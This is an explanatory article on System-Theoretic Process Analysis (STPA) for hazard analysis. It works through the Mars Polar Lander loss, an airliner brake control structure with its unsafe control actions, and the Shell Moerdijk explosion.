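# Hazard analysis of cyber-physical systems with control-structure models and unsafe control actions

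## What is hazard analysis, and why treat safety as a control problem?

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to work out how a system could cause harm, so that they can change its design or operation before it does. Much of the current debate concerns cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on physical equipment, such as an aircraft, a car or a chemical plant. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed with students and colleagues. The analyst models the system as controllers that give commands and receive information, asks when each command would be dangerous, and turns the answers into constraints on the design.

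Most other methods are older. Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from one unwanted event and breaks it down into combinations of lower-level events joined by AND and OR. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts and works upward, listing how each can fail and the effects of each failure. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team reviews a plant for deviations from its intended operation, such as a pipe with no flow. Leveson argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that these methods are based on the assumption that accidents come from failing parts, or from deviations that make parts fail. She thinks this assumption is too narrow for systems that software controls.

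### Losses, hazards and failures

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines STPA's vocabulary. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as a death, property damage, pollution, a failed mission, or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment.

Hazard analysis separates hazards from losses because engineers control only some of what produces a loss. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, the harm depends on the wind and on where people live. The plant's designers can't control the wind, but they can do something about the release, so the release is the hazard. It is still a hazard even if the wind blows the material out to sea and nobody is harmed.

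The description of a hazard also doesn't mention individual parts of the system. The handbook gives "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" as a hazard, and brake failure is one possible cause of it. An analyst who lists "brake failure" as the hazard will tend to miss ways an aircraft with working brakes can still hit something.

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as set by its requirements. In her example, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. A reliable system can still be unsafe, as when a chemical plant makes its product without interruption while leaking toxins.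 A system can also be unreliable but safe, if its parts break often but always leave it in a harmless state. Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, the higher pressure causes more damage.

### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's best-known example of an accident without a component failure is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never sent a signal from the surface. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. The board's findings, in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), are detailed enough to test Leveson's example.

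Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect ground contact. The descent engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software was to cut them as soon as any leg registered contact. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt produced a brief false signal in the sensors. JPL found that in most tests these signals lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would therefore always count, and one of 10 to 20 milliseconds might. When a false signal counted as a touchdown, the software set that leg's flag to "true" and never reset it.

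About a minute later, when the radar registered an altitude of 40 metres, the software checked for broken sensors and then enabled engine shutdown. It treated a sensor as broken if it showed contact at that moment. The jolt was long over, so none did, and the sensor that had given the false signal passed as healthy. Its flag was still true, so the conditions for cutting the engines were met. The board's chair, Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, put the lander's speed at about 13 metres per second at that height and about 22 at impact. The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second.

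The lander sent no data during its descent, so the evidence for this account comes from tests. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to cause a shutdown. The board saw "little doubt" about the probable cause, though Casani told the committee that the board could not rule out others. A test engineer working on the 2001 lander found the flaw by accident, after pressing the button that simulated touchdown too early, letting go, and being surprised when the engines later cut out. The 2001 team fixed the problem with one line of code that reset the flag.

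Leveson writes that the legs and the software both performed as their requirements specified. JPL's account mostly supports this. The false signal was normal behaviour for the sensors, as a leg test in June 1997 had already shown, and the software met its own specification. But the system-level requirements prohibited any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres (later 40) above the surface, and JPL found that engineers had omitted this requirement when they wrote the software specification. Whether the software failed therefore depends on which document defines its intended function. It failed by the system requirements, and Casani described it as "not properly implemented". By either standard, no part broke or wore out, and a backup computer running the same code would also have cut the engines.

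The system requirements called for the software to begin reading the sensors early to even out the load on the processor, because uneven load had caused trouble on other missions. Leveson and Thomas's handbook incorrectly describes this as the software engineers' decision. Testing did not catch the resulting fault. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), neither the software specification nor the test plans called for checks that the lander could withstand brief false signals. A full leg test in June 1998 might have exposed the fault, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, and the team did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

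A few months before the landing, NASA had lost the lander's companion craft, and JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that might go wrong with the lander. They used an older method, fault tree analysis, and identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible problem. JPL records that they set the worry aside after Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described how the software worked and how it had been tested. Leveson and Thomas therefore go too far when they write that methods that break a system into parts "cannot" identify causes like this one. The experts identified the right event but dismissed it because they were given a wrong account of the code, and an STPA team with the same account might have made the same mistake.

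### The control loop

Leveson proposes analysing such accidents the way a control engineer would. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, issues control actions (commands) to a controlled process and receives feedback, which is information about that process. It uses the feedback to maintain a process model, which is what it believes about the state of the process and its surroundings. A person's process model is usually called a mental model. In a program, the process model is the values of some variables, and "believes" means only that the variables hold those values. The control algorithm is the rule the controller uses to choose control actions based on its process model. Here is the lander's last minute in those terms.

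| Part of the loop | In the Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|
| Controller | The descent software |
| Controlled process | The lander, descending on its engines |
| Control action | Shut down the engines |
| Feedback | Contact signals from the legs; altitude from the radar |
| Process model | For each leg, a touchdown flag and the health of the sensor; whether shutdown is enabled |
| Control algorithm | If the flag is true, the sensor healthy and shutdown enabled, cut the engines |

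The rule in the bottom row was reasonable, since a lander on the ground must stop its engines at once. The error was in the process model, which showed the lander on the ground when it was 40 metres up. The model became wrong because the sensors gave the same feedback for a leg snapping open as for a leg touching Mars, and it stayed wrong because later, correct readings did not change the flag. An engineer looking for broken parts along this path would find none, but one who asked how the process model could differ from reality would have a reason to ask what else besides the ground could trigger the sensors.

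The same loop describes people, and in the interesting cases, a person and a program often have different process models. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because of the soft touchdown and a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trigger. The aircraft's systems therefore blocked the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and, with little runway left, raised engine power to stop faster. The engines pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

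### STAMP, STPA and CAST

The underlying theory is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which holds that losses happen when nothing adequately enforces the constraints on a system's behaviour. A constraint states what the system or a controller must or must not do to prevent a hazard. For example, the lander's engines must not stop before touchdown. Component failures, such as a failed valve or a dead sensor, can break a constraint, but so can missing software requirements, late feedback, conflicting commands from two controllers and bad management decisions. Leveson counts training, company procedures and government regulation as controls, along with interlocks and backup parts. Her 2026 article also redefines risk as depending on how well the controls can enforce the constraints, whereas the usual definition combines the probability of failures with their severity.

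In this view, managers and engineers are controllers too. The lander's system engineers had written a suitable constraint, the sentence about 12 metres, but it did not reach the programmers. The engineer responsible for the touchdown sensors, who would probably have known about the false signals, did not attend the code reviews.

STAMP is a broad theory that is hard to refute, because after almost any accident someone can point to a control that was missing or too weak. Leveson and Thomas themselves call it "a model or set of assumptions about how accidents occur". Its value depends on whether the methods people build on it help engineers find problems they would otherwise have missed.

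The two most widely used are STPA and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). Engineers apply STPA before a loss, preferably while they can still change the design cheaply, and investigators apply CAST after one. Leveson used CAST on the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. During a restart, ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst in the reactors and produced gas. A protection system shut the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices. In CAST, the investigator asks why the people and programs in control acted as they did. Leveson found that both operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated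 the tests.

STAMP has roots in the "System Safety" that American aerospace engineers developed in the 1950s for military aircraft and missiles, and in Jens Rasmussen's later work in Europe. Leveson came to the subject from computer science, after an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her about a problem with "software safety" on a torpedo project. In the preface to *Engineering a Safer World*, she recalls that by about 2000 she was discouraged because engineers were diligently doing safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She introduced STAMP in a 2004 paper, which Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* summarises. In December of that year, Leveson (2004) argued in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* that analyses based on failure events have trouble accounting for software errors, complex human decisions and organisational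 risks.

The 2011 book presented the theory in full and described the core of STPA as two numbered steps, one to find the hazardous control actions and one to find their causes. The 2018 handbook also numbered the preparation, for a total of four steps. Leveson's 2026 restatement addresses the process industry, where HAZOP is still the usual method, and she reports wide use of STPA in aviation, defence and car making. She and Thomas maintain that STPA finds more than the older methods do, a claim that has to be tested by comparative studies.

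In the handbook's form, the four steps are:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis, by naming the losses to prevent, the hazards that lead to them and the constraints that would rule those hazards out.
2. Model the control structure, which shows who commands what and who reports to whom, as a set of feedback loops.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions: commands that, given or withheld in a particular context, lead to a hazard in the worst case.
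4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how the system could carry out a safe one wrongly or not at all.

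## How is a system modelled as controllers and feedback loops?

The first two steps of STPA produce short lists and a diagram. Leveson and Thomas illustrate these steps with an airliner's wheel brakes, which slow the aircraft after landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff. The pilots can brake manually or let a computer, the brake system control unit (BSCU), brake automatically.

### Losses and hazards

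The analysts start by listing the stakeholders, such as users, operators and manufacturers. They ask what each one values and turn each answer into a loss. For an aircraft, the list might be:

- L-1: loss of life or injury
- L-2: loss of or damage to the aircraft
- L-3: loss of or damage to objects outside it
- L-4: loss of the mission, here the transport of passengers
- L-5: loss of customer satisfaction

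The list includes both death and the loss of customer satisfaction, and the stakeholders can rank the losses. Every later result is linked to this list, so engineers who are short of time can start with the results that lead to L-1.

The analysts then write each hazard in a fixed form, which names the system, an unsafe condition and the losses that can follow. Leveson and Thomas give four for aircraft:

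| Hazard | Linked losses |
|---|---|
| H-1: Two aircraft in flight come closer together than the separation rules allow | L-1, L-2, L-4, L-5 |
| H-2: The airframe loses its structural integrity | L-1, L-2, L-4, L-5 |
| H-3: An aircraft on the ground strays off its taxiway, runway or apron | L-1, L-2, L-5 |
| H-4: An aircraft on the ground comes too close to other objects | L-1, L-2, L-5 |

Reviewers can use the links to check the analysis. For example, H-4 has no link to L-3, which looks like a mistake in the handbook, because an aircraft that hit a fuel truck would almost certainly damage the truck.

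"Brake failure" doesn't fit the form because it describes a part, not the whole aircraft. It is a possible cause of H-3 or H-4, so it belongs in a later step. An aircraft can also leave the runway with all its equipment working, as in an accident that Leveson and Thomas describe. The software kept the thrust reversers locked until it detected that the aircraft had landed, based partly on the weight on the wheels and how fast they spun. The runway was so wet that the wheels skimmed over the water, and the software did not detect the landing. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft overran the runway and hit a small hill.

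A hazard must also be something the designers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" could lead to a loss in bad enough conditions, but it is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list of hazards should define what unsafe means.

One rule of thumb, with no theory behind it, is to list no more than about seven to ten hazards. A longer list often contains unnecessary detail, which makes it harder for reviewers to notice what is missing. Analysts can group the hazards and add the detail back later as sub-hazards.

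### From hazards to constraints

Analysts derive a system-level constraint by inverting a hazard. H-2, the loss of airframe integrity, becomes a requirement that the airframe keep its integrity under worst-case conditions. Analysts can also write constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if two aircraft come too close in flight, something must detect it and keep them from colliding. The constraint doesn't yet specify a solution, such as a collision avoidance system, because doing so could rule out a better one.

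Inverting H-4 is just as easy, but the result is not much use to a brake designer, who needs to know what "too close" means and what the brakes have to do about it. Leveson and Thomas therefore ask what has to be controlled to prevent H-4. Their answer is deceleration, acceleration and steering, which gives ten sub-hazards:

| Controlled quantity | Sub-hazards of H-4 |
|---|---|
| Deceleration | H-4.1: too little on landing, in a rejected takeoff or while taxiing<br>H-4.2: uneven, so that the aircraft turns towards other objects<br>H-4.3: any deceleration after V1 during takeoff |
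| Acceleration | H-4.4: too much while taxiing<br>H-4.5: uneven, so that the aircraft turns towards other objects<br>H-4.6: too little during takeoff<br>H-4.7: any acceleration during landing or when parked<br>H-4.8: acceleration that continues during a rejected takeoff |
| Steering | H-4.9: too little to follow the taxiway, runway or apron path<br>H-4.10: steering that takes the aircraft off that path |

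V1 is the speed beyond which the crew should continue the takeoff, because too little runway remains to stop safely. Even working brakes can therefore cause a hazard (H-4.3) if they come on after V1.

The three deceleration sub-hazards lead to three constraints, which the handbook numbers SC-6.1 to SC-6.3:

- SC-6.1: The aircraft must begin to slow within a set number of seconds of landing or of a rejected takeoff, and at no less than a set rate. Leveson and Thomas leave both numbers to be determined.
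- SC-6.2: Uneven deceleration must not make the crew lose directional control or take the aircraft off the taxiway, runway or apron.
- SC-6.3: Nothing may decelerate the aircraft after V1 during takeoff.

Leveson and Thomas call this refinement optional and suggest that beginners try a smaller system that doesn't need it. Here it leads directly to the control structure, because something must enforce each constraint.

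### Building the control structure

SC-6.1 requires a way to slow the aircraft. Wheel brakes and reverse thrust can both do this, so the first sketch includes them as subsystems. The analysts then ask who or what controls the wheel brakes. Early in a project this is still undecided, and the constraints can help to decide it. The crew could do all the braking, but Leveson and Thomas add the BSCU so that the aircraft can brake automatically on landing or in a rejected takeoff.

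Next, the analysts divide the work of meeting the constraints among the parts of the system:

| Part | Responsibility | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel brakes | R-1: slow the wheels when the BSCU or the crew commands it | SC-6.1 |
| BSCU | R-2: apply the brakes when the crew requests it | SC-6.1 |
| BSCU | R-3: pulse the brakes in a skid (anti-skid) | SC-6.2 |
| BSCU | R-4: brake automatically on landing or in a rejected takeoff (autobrake) | SC-6.1 |
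| Flight crew | R-5: decide when to brake | SC-6.1, SC-6.3 |
| Flight crew | R-6: choose automatic, normal or manual braking | SC-6.1 |
| Flight crew | R-7: set up the BSCU and autobrake in advance | SC-6.1 |
| Flight crew | R-8: monitor braking and, in a malfunction, disable the BSCU and brake manually | SC-6.1, SC-6.2 |

The last column lists SC-6.3, which prohibits braking after V1, only beside the crew's decision in R-5. This leaves a gap, because the BSCU can also apply the brakes and none of its responsibilities covers takeoff after V1. The handbook addresses this in the next step, where it lists braking during a normal takeoff as one of the BSCU's unsafe commands.

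The control actions follow from the responsibilities. The crew needs a manual brake command for R-5 and R-6, a way to arm and set the BSCU for R-6 and R-7, and a way to disarm it for R-8. The BSCU needs a command that applies the brakes.

To find the feedback, the analysts work backwards. For each responsibility, they ask what the controller's process model has to contain, and then what information would keep it accurate. These are the handbook's entries for anti-skid and autobrake:

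| BSCU responsibility | Process model | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse brakes in a skid (anti-skid) | Aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds; inertial reference unit |
| Engage brakes automatically on landing or rejected takeoff (autobrake) | Aircraft has landed; takeoff is rejected | Weight on wheels; throttle lever angle |

An inertial reference unit measures the aircraft's motion. If the wheels are turning much more slowly than that motion implies, the tyres are skidding. The throttle matters for the autobrake because pilots pull it back when they abandon a takeoff. No sensor directly detects that the aircraft has landed or that a takeoff has been rejected, so the BSCU has to infer both from the signals shown in the table. The weight-on-wheels switches are the kind that did not trigger after the soft touchdown in Moscow.

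The crew also needs feedback. Under R-8, the pilots must disable a malfunctioning BSCU, so they need a way to detect the malfunction, such as fault messages. The analysts can then model the BSCU in more detail. Leveson and Thomas divide it into an autobrake controller and a hydraulic controller.

### How to read the diagram

Vertical position in the diagram shows authority. Commands go down, feedback goes up, and horizontal arrows carry other information between controllers at the same level. The BSCU sits between the crew and the brakes, so it both controls the brakes and is a process that the crew controls. Air traffic control sits above the crew.

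The arrows show functions rather than physical parts, so an analyst labels one "BSCU power on/off", not "BSCU button". When a remote pilot steers a drone, a command may pass through a console, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite, but at first the analyst draws a single arrow. Two or three pilots can share one box marked "flight crew". Analysts usually add sensors and the devices that carry out commands in step four. A team can therefore begin before choosing any hardware, with as little as one controller, one control action and one controlled process.

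An arrow from air traffic control to the crew means that controllers on the ground can send instructions, or will be able to once the system exists. It doesn't guarantee that they send the right ones, that the radio works or that the pilots obey. Pilots should sometimes disobey to keep the flight safe.

Influence counts as control only when it comes with authority. Pilots who declare an emergency will get a response from air traffic control, but they have no authority over it, so the declaration counts as feedback. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes in this classification usually do little harm. If an analyst draws a command as feedback, the team will not examine it in step three, but step four covers late or missing feedback, so the team should find the same problem there. This check works only if the team carries out step four thoroughly, and it does not show that two teams would draw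 the same structure.

Some design flaws are already visible at this stage. In the brake example, the wheels take commands from both the crew and the BSCU. If a pilot brakes gently while the autobrake commands hard braking, the design must specify which command prevails. Leveson and Thomas compare several arrangements. Two controllers that act independently can respond quickly, but each may assume that the other has dealt with a problem. A strict chain of command makes responsibilities clearer, but it is slower and depends on the controller in the middle. A third option is to have the pilots normally brake through the automation but let them bypass it in an emergency.

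The diagram can also show a controller that lacks the feedback it needs, or feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it. Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz supplied the handbook with a real case of missing feedback. Pilots kept breaking the pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, and the simulator's software did not reproduce this movement. Without that cue, the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Adding the movement to the software was a better solution than strengthening the pedals, though stronger pedals might also have stopped the breakages.

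### Managers and regulators at Shell Moerdijk

The same kind of loop can describe an organisation. In Leveson's 2026 article, the controller holds responsibility, its authority is the set of control actions it can take, and accountability comes at least partly through feedback. Her most detailed example is the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant on 3 June 2014, which injured two people.

In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson drew a control structure that runs from the chemical process up through the process control system, the operators, plant management and Shell's global management to the Dutch regulators. She worked mainly from the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's official investigation report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), and filled the gaps from Shell's website and her general knowledge of the industry. She admits that her diagram "almost surely does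 not match" Shell's real organisation, but thinks this matters little because somebody should have held each responsibility. That is reasonable for finding missing controls, but the diagram is weaker evidence about which department was at fault.

On the evening of the explosion, the operators were restarting a unit after replacing its catalyst, and were heating it with liquid ethylbenzene. Shell did this only once every three or four years, and neither the panel operator nor the team leader had done it before. At about 21:00 the panel operator thought the temperature was rising too slowly, and about half an hour later added more heat. The screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were changing. The reactors also had too few sensors to detect hot spots, which were forming where the catalyst had stayed dry. At 22:16 the protection system closed the gas outlet, and nobody reopened it.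 The temperature alarms sounded 23 seconds before the reactor exploded at 22:48.

The operators' decisions make more sense given what they received from the levels above. Shell's design data specified heating at 30°C per hour and a nitrogen flow of 475 kilograms per hour to help spread the liquid over the catalyst. Neither figure was in the work instructions. Operators had written the instructions themselves, largely from earlier versions, because they found the design book too intricate to use. Staff at Shell Projects and Technology, the division that designed the plant, approved them. On the night, the team agreed to heat at 50°C per hour, and the nitrogen flow was 240 kilograms per hour.

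Better instructions would have helped but not solved the whole problem. Shell later calculated that the unit needed about 1,700 kilograms of nitrogen per hour, so the designers' figure was far too low. The designers also still relied on the finding about ethylbenzene from a 1977 test, according to *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, a summary from the Dutch engineers' society KIVI. In 2010 a plant of the same design in Nanhai, China, had a runaway reaction that reached hundreds of degrees above the design temperature. Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak, and the company did not reconsider whether ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst.

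For their own feedback on process safety, plant managers relied mainly on the number of leaks. That number had been falling, but it did not measure the risk of an unexpected reaction inside a closed vessel.

The regulators' loop had a different weakness. Dutch inspectors mostly checked that companies had the right procedures on paper, with spot checks on whether staff followed them. Shell Moerdijk ranked highest for risk among 72 companies in its province, but it also scored well on safety management. A good score could reduce the number of inspection days, leaving inspectors fewer chances to find out if the score was wrong. In the five years before the explosion, they examined how Shell identified hazards only once, in 2011, rated it "moderate" and did not follow up. DutchNews.nl's *Shell fined €2.5m over blast and leak at Moerdijk plant* (2019) reports that a court found Shell in breach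 of environmental and workplace safety law over the explosion and a chemical leak 18 months later.

Leveson presents Moerdijk as an accident in which the safety devices worked as designed until the vessels burst. The evidence supports this for the valves and the outlet, but it is less clear for the control software. In her earlier analysis, Leveson wrote that a programmable controller performed a reset after the first high-level alarm that night but not after the second, so the gas outlet stayed closed. The Dutch investigators could not explain why, and she recommended examining the software closely. Her 2026 article instead describes the missing reset as a design decision. If the controller was supposed to reset both times, then one of the safety controls did not work as intended.

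### What the model leaves out

An analyst cannot run a control structure as a simulation to see, for example, how fast a reactor heats up. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it also does not typically show how close components are to one another or how a fire would spread between them.

The locations of people and equipment both mattered at Moerdijk. The two injured people worked for contractors and were opposite the unit when the pressure wave and burning catalyst pellets hit them. The explosions also disabled the remote-controlled containment valves, and the fire kept staff away from the manual ones for hours. In a diagram, the arrow from the operators to those valves would look the same whether or not the valves were next to the reactor. Leveson identified these problems, but she took them from the investigators' account of events. The aircraft example has the same limitation. If the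 hydraulic lines for normal and backup braking ran side by side, a burst tyre might cut both, and the control structure would still show two independent ways to brake.

Shared power supplies are also easy to miss. In 2013, two lithium-ion batteries on passenger aircraft malfunctioned within two weeks of each other. The aircraft had a system to clear smoke by opening and closing valves, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system. Leveson and Thomas let analysts draw inputs that are neither commands nor feedback, so analysts can include a power supply in the diagram if they think of it.

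## How are unsafe control actions found and turned into constraints?

The control structure shows which commands each controller can give. In step three, the analysts check these commands for unsafe control actions (UCAs). A command is a UCA if giving or withholding it in a particular context leads, in the worst case, to a hazard listed in step one. If that list includes a failed mission, a command that harms nothing but the mission is also unsafe.

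### The five parts of a UCA

Engineers would not put a command into a design if it were always dangerous, so every UCA has to state when the danger arises. The BSCU, for example, should brake on landing but not during a normal takeoff. Leveson and Thomas write the takeoff case in five parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | BSCU autobrake |
| Type | provides |
| Control action | the Brake command |
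| Context | during a normal takeoff |
| Link to hazards | H-4.3 (deceleration after V1), H-4.6 (too little acceleration during takeoff) |

The context can include the weather, the state of the aircraft or the controller, earlier commands, or a programmed value such as a rate of descent. It has to describe circumstances, not results. Leveson and Thomas give "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command resulting in a collision" as an example of a mistake. A designer who reads it learns that braking can lead to a collision, but not when the computer should not brake.

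Reviewers use the links between UCAs and hazards to check that each UCA matters, but the links are sometimes wrong. In two places, the handbook links braking during takeoff to H-4.5, which is uneven acceleration, instead of H-4.6. If an analyst finds a dangerous command that can't be linked to any listed hazard, the list probably has a gap, and the team should fill it.

### The four types

A control action can be unsafe because the controller

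- does not provide it,
- provides it,
- provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or applies it too long.

Analysts usually make a table with a column for each type and a row for each command. Here is the handbook's row for the autobrake's Brake command, turned on its side:

| Type | Unsafe control actions of the BSCU autobrake | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: does not brake during the landing roll when the BSCU is armed | H-4.1 |
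| Provided | UCA-2: brakes during a normal takeoff | H-4.3, H-4.6 |
| | UCA-5: brakes too weakly during the landing roll | H-4.1 |
| | UCA-6: brakes unevenly, or to one side, during the landing roll | H-4.1, H-4.2 |
| Too early, too late, out of order | UCA-3: brakes more than a set number of seconds after touchdown | H-4.1 |
| Stopped too soon, applied too long | UCA-4: stops braking on landing before the aircraft has slowed to a set taxi speed | H-4.1 |

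Five of the six lead to H-4.1, too little deceleration, but they are separate problems. A computer could start braking at the right moment on every landing and still brake too weakly or release the brakes too soon.

UCA-5 and UCA-6 exist because the BSCU specifies how hard to brake as well as whether to brake, and it can send different amounts to the two sides. For any command that includes a value, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider too much, too little and the wrong direction. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) adds commands that a controller repeats when it shouldn't.

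Of the two timing types, "stopped too soon or applied too long" applies only to commands that last for some time. If the BSCU brakes for as long as it sends the command, it can start on time and still stop too soon, which is UCA-4. The designers might instead give it two commands, Start Brake and Stop Brake. Neither has a duration, so the same problem becomes a Stop Brake command that comes too early. Asare, Lach and Stankovic (2013) make a related distinction in *FSTPA-I*, a mathematical version of this step, between commands that take effect at once and commands that take time. Only a command that takes time can stop before it takes effect. In one of their examples, an operator closing the door on a high-energy power source may stop halfway.

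Analysts identify UCAs for people the same way as for computers. One UCA for the flight crew is that they do not power off the BSCU when the wheel brakes behave abnormally, which can also lead to H-4.1. The duration column doesn't apply to Power Off because it is a one-time command. If the BSCU stays off too long, analysts record the problem under Power On, as a command the crew gives too late or not at all.

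### Why the context is the true state

The context in a UCA has to describe the actual conditions, whatever the controller's process model contains. For UCA-2, that context is a normal takeoff. Leveson and Thomas count it as a mistake to write "the autobrake brakes when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", because an error in the process model is one possible cause of the UCA, and causes are covered in step four.

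An unsafe control action (UCA) should state the actual condition that makes the action unsafe, not just the controller's false belief, for two reasons. First, a programming error might cause the autobrake to brake during takeoff even though its process model correctly shows a takeoff, and a UCA that mentions only the false belief would leave that case out. Second, the wording affects the constraint that analysts derive from the UCA. Engineers can design and test for "Do not brake during a normal takeoff," but a computer cannot follow "Do not brake when you wrongly believe the aircraft is landing," because it has no way to detect that its process model is wrong.

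For the Mars Polar Lander, Thomas states the UCA as the computer shutting down the engines while the spacecraft is in the air. He separately records the incorrect belief that the spacecraft was on the ground. Analysts could have written that UCA before anyone knew about the false signals from the legs.

A controller can act only on its model of the process, so the BSCU can meet a constraint against braking during normal takeoffs only if its feedback lets it distinguish a normal takeoff from a landing and from a rejected takeoff.

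### Safeguards and long lists

Leveson and Thomas keep UCA-1 on the list even though the pilots can bypass the BSCU and brake manually, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and manual braking may not work or may not be enough. They apply the same reasoning to UCA-2. If the autobrake comes on early in the takeoff, the pilots may notice and disable the BSCU without consequence, but in the worst case it comes on just after V1 with a strong tailwind, and they can't react in time.

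They also argue that the constraint is worth having even with a good backup, because nobody would deliberately design a BSCU that fails to brake on landing. In an early analysis there may be no backups to consider, since one purpose of the UCAs is to show where the design needs backups.

The lists of unsafe control actions can get very long. Analysts consider four types for each command, each type can have several contexts, and they can't delete an entry just because a safeguard covers it. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a case study of electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, describes a "massive number of results" that take much time and effort to manage.

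The length depends partly on what counts as one UCA. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) includes a method that counts problems at sensors, controllers and actuators (the devices that carry out commands), and follows each problem along every path to an actuator. With four types of problem, the total is

N = 4 × (A + C × A + S × C × A)

where A, C and S are the numbers of actuators, controllers and sensors. A system with three actuators, two controllers and five sensors would have 4 × (3 + 6 + 30) = 156 UCAs. In the handbook's form, the same system has 24 table cells to consider if each controller has one command for each actuator, because faulty sensors wait until step four. But a cell can hold several contexts, so the handbook's list can also grow long.

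The usual reply to the objection is to rank the UCAs rather than cut them, so that engineers can deal with the most critical ones first. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* argues that every UCA is relevant and that overlooking any of them would cast doubt on whether the analysis is complete. But different stakeholders may rank the same UCAs differently, and people who see only the final ranking can't tell what it was based on.

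Ranking helps engineers decide where to start, but it doesn't reduce the total work if they still have to deal with every entry. Ranking by the severity of the loss fits a worst-case analysis, but moving a UCA down the list because the pilots would probably catch it brings back the assumption that Leveson and Thomas wanted to exclude.

Another study of the same kind of aircraft, *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), linked each UCA directly to losses rather than to hazards. Experts who did not know STPA found it easier to see what was at stake with this approach. But a loss such as "death or injury" is less useful to a designer than a hazard such as "too little deceleration on landing".

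### From UCAs to constraints

To turn a UCA into a controller constraint, the analysts invert it. If braking during a normal takeoff is unsafe, the BSCU must not brake during a normal takeoff. The six UCAs give six constraints, and three of them contain a value that Leveson and Thomas mark "TBD", for "to be determined":

| Constraint on the BSCU autobrake | Value to be determined |
|---|---|
| C-1: must brake during the landing roll when the BSCU is armed | |
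| C-2: must not brake during a normal takeoff | |
| C-3: must brake within a set time of touchdown | Time in seconds |
| C-4: must not stop braking in the landing roll before a set taxi speed | Speed |
| C-5: must not brake below a set level during the landing roll | Level of braking |
| C-6: must not brake unevenly, or to one side, during the landing roll | |

C-2 closes the gap in the BSCU's responsibilities. It is also stricter than the system-level constraint SC-6.3 because it covers the whole of a normal takeoff, including the period before V1, when braking can leave the aircraft with too little acceleration.

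The analysis shows which values the engineers need but not what they should be. For that, the engineers need ordinary calculations and tests. As a simple illustration, suppose an aircraft touches down at speed v, rolls for t seconds before the brakes take hold, and then slows at a constant rate a. Ignoring everything else that slows it, the distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 70 metres per second, with a delay of 2 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 140 + 980 = 1,120 metres to stop. Each further second of delay adds 70 metres. C-3 limits part of t and C-5 affects a, so the engineers must choose the two values together. They must also leave time for the hydraulics. If SC-6.1 requires the aircraft to start slowing within 3 seconds of landing and the hydraulics take half a second, the BSCU has at most 2.5 seconds to detect the landing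 and send the command.

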